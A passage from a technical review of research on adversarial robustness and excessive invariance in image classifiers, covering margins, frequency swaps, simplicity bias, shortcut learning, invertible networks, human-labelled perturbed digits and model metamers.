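| A random three-dimensional part of the noise | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| A random three-dimensional part of the whole space | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The median of 2.50 is puzzling, because points at 5 and −5 are 5 away from a boundary halfway between them. The classes may have been 5 apart rather than 10, which would not affect the comparison between the rows.

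The network's boundary is much closer along the useful direction than along the noise. The last row shows why the directions must match the features. Three random directions out of 100 capture some of the useful direction, which lowers the margin from 102 to about 28 and makes useful and useless directions harder to tell apart.

The invariance to noise is only approximate. For example, a linear classifier's weights might be a sum of labelled training points, as in the one trained on perturbed images with random labels. After 10,000 points, its weight in the useful direction is 10,000 × 5 = 50,000, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a weight of about √10,000 = 100 in each of its 99 directions. Together, the noise weights have a length of about 1,000, so the margin along the noise is about 50 times the margin along the useful direction. More data would raise this ratio, but it would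 remain finite for any finite dataset.

The deep network was less invariant to the noise than logistic regression, a linear model. On the same kind of data, logistic regression had a median margin of 38.3 along the noise, about 15 times its margin in the useful direction, compared with a ratio of about 5 for the deep network.

### Moving and removing frequencies

The useful directions in photographs are unknown, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins using the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad gradations of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. Networks had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones on MNIST and ImageNet. The margins were more even on CIFAR-10.

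The pattern could have come from the networks themselves, for example if convolutional networks respond weakly to fine detail regardless of the data. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. The swap loses no information but makes the images unrecognisable to people. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins swapped too, so the invariance to high frequencies must depend largely on the data.

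The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may have had some influence. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet also fell, from 76.15% to 68.12%, although training on the swapped images stopped early, at epoch 68 of 90. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed.

Removing frequencies tests more directly whether small margins mark useful features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made a low-pass version of CIFAR-10 that keeps only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequency components, and a high-pass version of MNIST that drops the lowest 14 by 14 of its 28 by 28 components.

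| Network | Training images | Accuracy on original test images | Accuracy on filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.03% | 27.45% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Low frequencies only | 89.67% | 88.51% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | Original | 99.53% | 15.73% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | High frequencies only | 88.38% | 98.71% |

On CIFAR-10, training without high frequencies made the network nearly invariant to them. In the highest band, 95% of the test images had a margin of at least about 5, ten times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. The network does well on the original images because it ignores their extra detail. The ordinary network has boundaries at high frequencies, so removing the detail moves many images across them. The size of the effect depends on the architecture, since an ordinary VGG-19 still classified 61.4% of the low-pass images correctly.

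The MNIST rows show that a large margin doesn't always mean the information is useless. High frequencies alone are enough for 98.71% accuracy, yet networks trained on ordinary digits have large margins at those frequencies. Networks thus seem to form boundaries only along directions that separate the training classes, though not along all of them.

Removing features from the training data also removes the boundaries they produced. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images together, and it reached 86.59% accuracy on the low-pass test images and 57.29% on the high-pass ones. After 30 more epochs on low-pass images alone, high-pass accuracy fell to 10.01%, which is chance level, and the margins at high frequencies became very large. Training erased the old boundaries even though they had not reduced low-pass accuracy. Another 30 epochs on both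 sets brought high-pass accuracy back up to 59.11%.

### How small shifts produce large invariances

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues next gave a network data in which two directions each separated the classes perfectly. In the first direction, the classes are at ε and −ε, so one straight boundary is enough. In the second, the classes alternate across twelve bands spaced 10 units apart, so the network needs eleven boundaries. Those boundaries can stay 5 units from every point, while a boundary in the first direction can stay only ε away, which is much closer when ε is small.

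When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating bands and was almost invariant to the first direction. Once ε passed 0.5, it abruptly switched to the straight boundary and became largely invariant to the bands. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit therefore changed the network's sensitivity in a direction along which no point had moved.

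The network also ended up with the more fragile solution. At ε = 0.5, the straight boundary is at most half a unit from the data, compared with the 5 units that the bands allow. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave the same result. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to place all the points of a class in one connected region, with a straight path between every pair if possible.

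They then used this sensitivity to explain adversarial training, which also shifts the training points slightly. In the planted dataset, if an attacker could move each point by ε, only the bands would still separate the classes. The network would have to form boundaries there and could become invariant to the first direction.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. During adversarial training of a DenseNet-121 with a Euclidean budget of 1, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, with hardly any high-frequency content. Margins increased at all frequencies, but most at high ones. The network had stopped using fine detail, even though the attack barely changed it. Its standard accuracy was 82.90%, compared with 93.03% after standard training.

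In Li and Li's model, adversarial training suppresses the feature that the attacker changes. Here the network also lost features that the attacker barely changed. If those features were useful, some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training may be a side effect that resisting the attack doesn't require. The measurements don't establish this, however, because they show where the perturbations and margins changed but not which features connected the two changes.

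When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated adversarial training on frequency-swapped CIFAR-10 images, the perturbations moved to high frequencies and the pattern of margins reversed. The pattern therefore depends on the data in adversarial training as well.

Modifying even a few training images can change the decision boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with correctly labeled adversarial versions, and trained it a little longer. Accuracy stayed at 90%, but the boundary moved much further from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images. Adversarial training presumably has to perturb the whole training set because each altered image mainly affects the boundary nearby.

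### Competition between colour, shape and texture

The switch between the straight boundary and the bands shows that a network may ignore a useful feature when another is present. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this competition with drawings that could combine any of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and measured how well a linear classifier could predict each property from the networks' activations.

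Much of this information was present before training. In an AlexNet with random weights, colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. Colour became much more readable than shape when those two were paired, and shape became more readable than texture when those two were paired. In some layers, the less readable property of the pair was harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

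A network may not use every feature that can be read from its representations. To measure which features a network uses, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small one on lists of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can compute. The other half contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or, an operation whose result depends on a combination of digits rather than any single digit. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. They then tested the network on data where only one feature was informative. Even when the easy feature had matched the label only 80% of the time in training, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature.

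### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, while a 5-slab feature, in which the classes alternate over five bands, needs four.

The main planted dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slabs, all of which predict the label perfectly. To test which features a trained network uses, the experiment replaces a feature's value in each test example with one drawn at random from the dataset, so the values remain realistic but no longer indicate the label. When the linear feature was scrambled, several kinds of network performed no better than chance. Scrambling all the slabs at once had no effect, and the networks' confidence stayed essentially the same. The result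 held with 249 complex features and one linear feature.

The networks were able to learn the slabs, since the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature. For a simplified dataset with one linear feature and one 3-slab, they also proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up with a much larger weight on the linear feature, even if the slab would give a much larger margin.

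Shah and colleagues planted a simple feature in real images by placing an MNIST digit above each CIFAR-10 picture. Automobiles always came with a zero and trucks with a one. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and scrambling the photographs did not change their output. Without digits, a GoogLeNet could tell automobiles from trucks 95.4% of the time. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result with ten digits and ten photographic classes. About 99% of a ResNet-18's predictions on the test images matched the digit.

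This is a clear case of excessive invariance produced by the training data. A person would label a photograph of a truck under a zero "truck", but the network would label it "automobile". The invariance also makes the network fragile, because an attacker has to change only the one feature the network uses. If a network used all 50 planted features, an attacker would have to change many of them at once. Shah and colleagues found single perturbations that each fooled a DenseNet-121 on most of the combined images, with 99.3% of the perturbation in the digit.

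Simplicity bias could also contribute to the transfer of adversarial examples. In the experiments with planted features, three very different architectures all learned the same simple feature, so they were vulnerable to almost the same perturbation. This explains transfer here without requiring a faint pattern in the data or a shortage of dimensions.

The bias can also lower standard accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label for only 95% of the examples, while every 7-slab predicted it for all of them. Networks trained on this data reached 94% to 95% test accuracy and did not use the slabs. They were less accurate and less robust than a network that used the slabs would have been, whereas in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the fragile classifier was more accurate than the robust one.

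Adversarial training raised margins somewhat by combining several simple features when there were any, but the networks remained invariant to all the complex ones. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that adversarial training leads a network to other features by hiding fragile ones. The difference may depend on how much of the simple feature remains after the attack. In the experiment with alternating bands, the network used the complex direction only when the simple one had almost vanished.

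### Predictive features and available features

A feature can be easy to extract because it is linear, or for other reasons, such as its size. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They plant a core feature that indicates the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that is less predictive. They make the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by a constant, which doesn't change the information in it.

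The two features are correlated, so even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One example network had a bias of 0.53. Bias grew with the number of layers and was much smaller in linear networks than in nonlinear ones.

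They also derived the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Let aᵢ be the amplification of feature i and μᵢ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2>a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

A feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the weaker feature if that feature's amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times the stronger feature's. By the same measure, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification.

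The formula shows which feature the model relies on more, but not how much more. The derivation uses several approximations, and the features differ only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that measures sensitivity, so the bias could be slight near the threshold. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut by a factor of 64.

One way to amplify a feature in an image is to make it larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the images. The network relied too much on the larger object, and with an availability ratio of 4 it did so even when the larger object was less predictive. This could help explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

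### Invariance to position, size and viewpoint

Many of the invariances people want from a classifier are to an object's position, its apparent size and the camera's viewpoint. Convolutional architecture provides partial invariance to position. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so when an object moves, the layer's response moves with it. Averaging over positions then discards much of the information about location. Standard convolutional networks have no comparable mechanism for size or viewpoint.

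Variation in the training data can teach a network invariances that its architecture lacks. In Hermann and Lampinen's drawings, every shape appeared in many positions, at angles between −45 and 45 degrees, and in different colours and textures. Networks trained to recognise the shapes contained less information about colour and texture than before training. But a linear classifier could still identify both properties from the networks' representations with better-than-chance accuracy, so some of that information remained.

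The linear calculation with 99 noise directions suggests that variation helps because a property that varies independently of the label gets little weight. If every training picture of a truck were a side view and every picture of an automobile were a front view, viewpoint would predict the label and the network could learn it as a feature.

Data augmentation creates such variation artificially by moving, cropping, rotating or recolouring the training images. According to Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, augmentation makes a network only partly invariant to the chosen changes. For instance, a network trained with random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not be robust to larger ones. Modas also points out that carefully chosen spatial shifts still greatly reduce accuracy, so neither convolution nor ordinary training guarantees invariance to position.

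Margins along fixed directions are poorly suited to measuring invariance to position, size and viewpoint. Moving a cat ten pixels to the left changes different pixels by different amounts in every photograph, so no single direction in pixel space corresponds to moving left. To separate the influence of data from that of architecture, an experiment would have to vary these three properties independently in the training set and compare several architectures on each version.

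### From planted features to photographs

Hermann and colleagues used more natural images from Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with pictures of land or water. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify the birds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on test images where the bird and background indicated different labels, much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Networks trained to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" were similarly oversensitive to smiling.

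Hermann and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are more available than birds, because predictivity cannot explain the result. On its own, this argument is nearly circular, because it defines availability as whatever predictivity doesn't explain. They therefore changed the background directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on the conflicting images. The effect also occurred in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

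The feature that networks favor in images with planted features isn't always the one they favor in photographs. Networks favored shape over texture in Hermann and Lampinen's drawings, but several studies that Hermann and colleagues cite found that ImageNet networks classify mainly by texture. The results differ possibly because the drawings confined texture to the shape, whereas textures in photographs can fill much of the picture. In work that Hermann and colleagues describe, networks increasingly classified by shape as the texture in the background faded. Which feature networks favor thus depends on how the images present each one.

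The planted features are also unusually predictive and easy to isolate. In the combined images of Shah and colleagues, the digit predicted the label perfectly and occupied its own half of the picture, so they could scramble it without affecting the photograph. The shape of a cat's head does not occupy a separate block of pixels, so changing it also alters outlines, shading and fur. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the simplicity bias they found applies to other datasets. Natural features may be imperfect individually but useful in combination, which would make learning several of them more useful to a network.

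## Images whose object changes while the prediction does not

When Shah and colleagues placed a digit above each photograph, their networks classified by the digit alone. Networks trained on ordinary images can be just as invariant. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) replaced the visible object in MNIST and ImageNet pictures without changing any of the network's class outputs.

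### Swapping the part that the classifier ignores

Most networks discard information at every layer, so nobody can recover the image from the final activations. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network F, which turns each image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. In the ImageNet version, the list has 150,528 numbers. The prediction depends only on 1,000 of them, the class outputs z_s, one for each label. The classifier ignores the rest, z_n. This design reduced accuracy only a little. The network mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50.

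To make a new picture, they joined the class outputs of one image x to the ignored numbers of another image x′ and ran the network backwards:

$$x_{new}=F^{-1}\big(z_s(x),\,z_n(x')\big)$$

Suppose x shows a dog and x′ shows a container ship. The network gives the new picture exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as x. The new pictures mostly looked like x′, with occasional coloured blotches. If the class outputs contained what people use to recognise a dog, the new picture in this example should look like a dog, perhaps with some of the ship's colours.

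Any function that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 gives the same output for a vast number of images, so it is no surprise that such pictures exist. It is more surprising that these looked like photographs of other objects, since one might expect nearly all images with the same output to look like noise.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same picture can count as either kind of error. It is a case of excessive invariance when compared with the dog photograph and of oversensitivity when compared with an unaltered photograph of the ship. When the size of the change is unlimited, the kind of error depends on the starting picture.

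The effect also occurs in non-invertible networks. A program adjusted the pixels of one picture for 3,000 steps, until a ResNet-152 produced nearly the same class outputs for it as for another picture. The adjusted picture still showed its original object.

### Why training leaves information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues blame much of this invariance on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Their explanation uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much z reveals about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing, so the information in the image splits into two parts:

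$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers add once the class outputs are known. With ten equally common digits, the label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the class outputs contain all 3.3 bits, the last term is zero and the loss can fall to nearly zero. But the ignored numbers may still contain the same 3.3 bits on their own, in other features that also identify the digit, and cross-entropy does not reward the network for using these as well.

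On MNIST the ignored numbers, z_n, did contain this duplicate information. A separate classifier trained only on z_n mislabelled 0.34% of the test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% that the network mislabelled using z_s.

Training on more data does not always prevent this. In an artificial task, Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. After 500,000 examples, the network classified every held-out point correctly, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

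### A loss that penalises leftover information

Their remedy trains a second classifier, with weights φ, to find the label in the ignored numbers, while the main network learns to make this impossible:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_\phi(y\mid z_n)\big]$$

Here p is the probability that the main network gives the correct label, and q is the probability that the second classifier gives it. The main network lowers this loss by raising p, as in standard training, and by lowering q. Another term pushes the ignored numbers towards independent normal distributions, which helps separate them from the class outputs.

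Jacobsen and colleagues proved that this can protect a network when the images later change. If z_n contains no information about the label, the change adds none to it, and knowing z_n never makes z_s more informative about the label, then the class outputs contain all the label information left in the changed images. The theorem does not guarantee the network's accuracy, because the network could still use that information incorrectly.

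On MNIST, the altered loss gave a test error of 0.38%, about the same as before, and swapping the ignored numbers now changed only the style of a digit. The error of the second classifier, which predicts the digit from the ignored numbers, rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. It could therefore still identify the digit in about 72% of cases, compared with 10% by guessing, although Jacobsen and colleagues describe the problem as fixed.

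They also planted shortcuts in MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge indicated the digit during training, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, which they shuffled at test time. These are the test errors:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
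| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, altered loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The two invertible networks differ only in the loss, so they give the fairer comparison. The altered loss prevented many errors, but the network trained with it still misclassified over a third of the digits when one pixel was removed from the images.

### How a perturbation budget can require a wrong answer

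The swapped pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) considered changes small enough to fit within the size limit used for adversarial training. They argued that training a classifier to resist larger perturbations can make it worse at detecting that the object has changed.

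For each image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. If the budget ε is larger than ε*(x), some allowed change turns x into an image of another class. A classifier that is fully robust at x still gives that image the original label, which is wrong but is scored as correct when measuring robust accuracy.

A budget below ε*(x) avoids the forced mistake, but it may not cover every change that people ignore. Ordinary distance measures do not match human judgment, so some images farther away than ε*(x) still show the original object. Robustness within the smaller budget guarantees nothing about these images, and a budget large enough to include them also includes images of other classes.

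An MNIST picture of a 3 has 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If turning 25 black pixels white closes the left side and makes it an 8, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √25 = 5. Raising every black pixel in the original 3 to 0.2 and lowering every white one to 0.8 makes it look a little washed out, but people still see a 3. This washed-out 3 is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6 from the original, which is further than the 8.

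No Euclidean budget includes the washed-out 3 and excludes the 8. A robust classifier with a budget of 4 may still misclassify the washed-out 3, and raising the budget to 5.6 forces it to label the 8 as a 3.

The maximum norm handles this pair better, putting the washed-out 3 at a distance of 0.2 and the 8 at a distance of 1, but it fails in other cases. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, which makes it very robust under this norm. Suppose someone fades a white 1 to a brightness of 0.6 and adds strokes of brightness 0.4 that turn it into a 4. No pixel has changed by more than 0.4, and rounding restores the original 1, so the prediction does not change. Adding a single white dot to the corner of the original would be a larger change under this norm, although people would still see a 1.

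Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a better distance measure is no easier than solving the original classification task. If images of the same class were always closer together under some measure than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image by finding the nearest of ten labelled examples, one per digit.

The argument is about training for robustness within a fixed distance, and it does not prove that every classifier must make one of the two kinds of error. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither. Requiring robustness within a distance greater than ε*(x) forces a mistake, whereas a smaller distance only allows mistakes.

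A classifier can also make both kinds of error for the same reason. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Their classifier decides which sphere a point is on by measuring its distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. It is right on nearly all random points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only the ignored coordinates, and the prediction stays the same. The attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere until more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then places it on the inner sphere.

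### Asking people to label altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument by changing MNIST digits within fixed limits and asking people what they saw. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers were robust to fairly large perturbations.

Their program started with a test digit and searched the training set for a similar image of another class. It could rotate the training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them and resize them. It then moved every pixel value of the test digit as far towards the matching image as a maximum-norm budget of 0.3 or 0.4 allowed.

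Another version limited the number of changed pixels instead. It grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to choose a convincing result. Successful examples changed a median of 25 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on a label other than the original:

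| Attack | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| Maximum change of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Maximum change of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Maximum change of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Maximum change of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% is uncertain because the counts for that attack add up to 107 images out of 100. The 2019 paper gives 48 in its text and 55% in its table.

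Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier that Zhang and colleagues (2019) had proved keeps the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 in the maximum norm. On the 100 images that the program made within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

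These two figures depend mostly on how often the attack changed the label people gave an image. A classifier whose predictions never changed under the attack would match people's labels on the 63% of program-made images that they did not relabel, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it covers the original labels, which no longer describe many of the altered images.

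For other classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues reported agreement only on the images that people had relabelled. One was an ordinary ResNet-18, one had received adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, and one was Binary-ABS, another robust MNIST classifier:

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Maximum change of 0.3 | Maximum change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
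| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The certified classifier's 63% cannot go in this table because it includes images that people did not relabel. The classifier gave only 4 of the 100 images a label other than the original, so it agreed with people on at most 4 of the 37 relabelled images, or 11%. The ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of them.

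Every robust classifier they tested did worse than the ordinary network on all three attacks, but the samples are small. The results for a maximum change of 0.3 come from only about 21 images, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven images. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the images with few changed pixels and on none of those with a maximum change of 0.3, so the size of the ordinary network's advantage is uncertain.

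Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement, although such small changes should rarely turn one digit into another. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an ordinary network to miss a change of object at 0.3. The forced mistakes described above occur only within the training budget, so they cannot explain this result.

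### Why ordinary test images do not reveal the problem

A classifier whose prediction stays the same when the object changes can still score well on MNIST, because the dataset's digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and few of its images resemble the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the high scores to overly robust features, which predict the label in a tidy dataset and survive large perturbations but do not define the object. They suggest the number of bright pixels as an example, since it helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but is not how people recognise one.

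Their mathematical model adapts the one by Tsipras and colleagues. One number, x₁, is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the label that people give. Another, x₂, is 1 or −1 and matches that label in, say, 99% of the collected data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is about 99% accurate, even if an attacker can change every number by up to 0.99. But relying on x₂ also makes the classifier wrong when an attacker changes the sign of x₁, which takes a change of only slightly more than 0.5, because the true label changes and the prediction does not.

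### Training against both kinds of error

If excessive invariance comes from features that people ignore, varying those features during training should reduce it. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly before adding adversarial perturbations. The resulting networks agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks trained with perturbations alone did. With large perturbation budgets, they still did worse than an ordinary network.

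Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small MNIST network on digits whose visible class had changed. They made 500 such images with Tramèr and colleagues' program and asked ten people to label them. To measure how often the network agreed with people, they used 100 hand-made images from that group's earlier study. They measured robust accuracy on 100 digits with perturbations of up to 0.3.

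| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement on hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image at once recovered more than half of the agreement lost in adversarial training but lowered robust accuracy by about ten points. Training on them one after the other was worse on both measures, because the networks lost much of their robustness in the later stage. The conflict is therefore less severe than it appears from adversarial training alone, but no network was best on both measures.

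The labels for retraining had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels assigned by the program instead, its standard accuracy fell to 7.9%. The program often assigns the wrong label, which fits the finding that many of its changes do not alter what people see.

### Colour images

The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the 0.3 common on MNIST. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, judged from example images that perturbations of 8/255 leave the visible object unchanged, that some pictures begin to look like another class at 16/255, and that many do at 32/255. If they are right, keeping the prediction constant within the usual budget should rarely force a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled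 people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another in which 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet image with a pineapple. The change has a Euclidean length of 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A length of 19 is far above the budgets of 3 to 5 in the ImageNet experiments described earlier, but an object that covers only a few pixels could disappear within a much smaller budget.

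In 2020 they expected the conflict to appear in other image tasks once researchers could train strongly robust networks for them. CIFAR-10 networks have since become more robust, but only against perturbations of up to 8/255, which rarely change the visible object, so this progress does not settle the question. Results from MNIST networks trained with small budgets suggest that excessive invariance could grow even at 8/255. Testing this would require people to label colour images in which the object has changed.

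There is indirect evidence of a conflict at 16/255. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the standard accuracy of a network with ordinary adversarial training fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute the drop to contradictory training examples, such as a frog perturbed to look partly like a deer but still labeled "frog". Larger perturbations are also harder to resist for other reasons, so the drop does not directly measure excessive invariance.

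Their altered training method treats the two kinds of perturbation differently once the budget has grown large enough. Half of the training steps then use perturbations that keep the picture similar to the original according to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed by a neural network, and the classifier is trained to give the same output for both pictures. The other steps use perturbations that may change the object. For these, the target is a mixture of the classifier's outputs for the original and for an even more strongly perturbed version, so the classifier can change its answer gradually as the picture changes.

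With a large network on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 58.04%, from 56.17% for the best earlier method tested. At 16/255, under attacks that tend to preserve the visible object, robust accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. Standard accuracy stayed at about 85.3%. These results show that the network resists perturbations better, but not that it detects more changes of object, because the method uses the network's own predictions in place of human labels.

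Addepalli and colleagues also found that the budget at which the object seems to change depends on the image's contrast. Perturbations that made low-contrast images look like another class left high-contrast ones recognisable. A single budget for a whole dataset can therefore be too large for some images and too small for others.

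## Images that a network cannot tell apart

Tramèr and colleagues tested changes they had chosen in advance, such as turning one digit into another. Researchers can also discover what a network ignores without choosing the changes first, by searching for images that produce nearly the same activations in it as a given photograph. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people recognise these images, which it calls model metamers. The name comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

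### How to make a model metamer

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Feather and colleagues choose one layer of a trained network and record all of its activations for the cat, A. They then feed in an image of random noise and record the same layer's activations, A′. The mismatch between the two is

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

A program then lowers the mismatch by changing the pixels in small steps, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to make their robustified images. After 24,000 steps, the image that began as noise produces almost the same activations as the cat image.

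Later layers compute their activations from the chosen layer's output, so once that layer matches, all later ones match too, including the class outputs. Earlier layers can still respond differently. A metamer made at a late layer therefore reflects everything the network has discarded up to that layer. Jacobsen and colleagues needed an invertible network for their swapped pictures, but this search works at any layer of an ordinary network.

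The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than the activations of randomly paired training images match each other. They also required the network to assign the metamer and the photograph to the same class.

If a network ignores only what people ignore when they name an object, such as its position or the lighting, then every metamer of a cat picture (an image the network cannot tell apart from it) would also look like a cat to people. A single unrecognisable metamer shows that the network ignores something people need in order to recognise the object.

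Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the test detects excessive invariance but not oversensitivity. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly, since the only image to match the cat photograph would be the photograph itself.

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in the metamer instead of comparing the metamer with the photograph. People notice many differences that don't affect what they call an object, and training a network only to classify doesn't require it to preserve those differences.

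### Recognition falls with depth

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People in an earlier laboratory version were right 88.8% of the time with unaltered photographs, and online participants did about as well or better.

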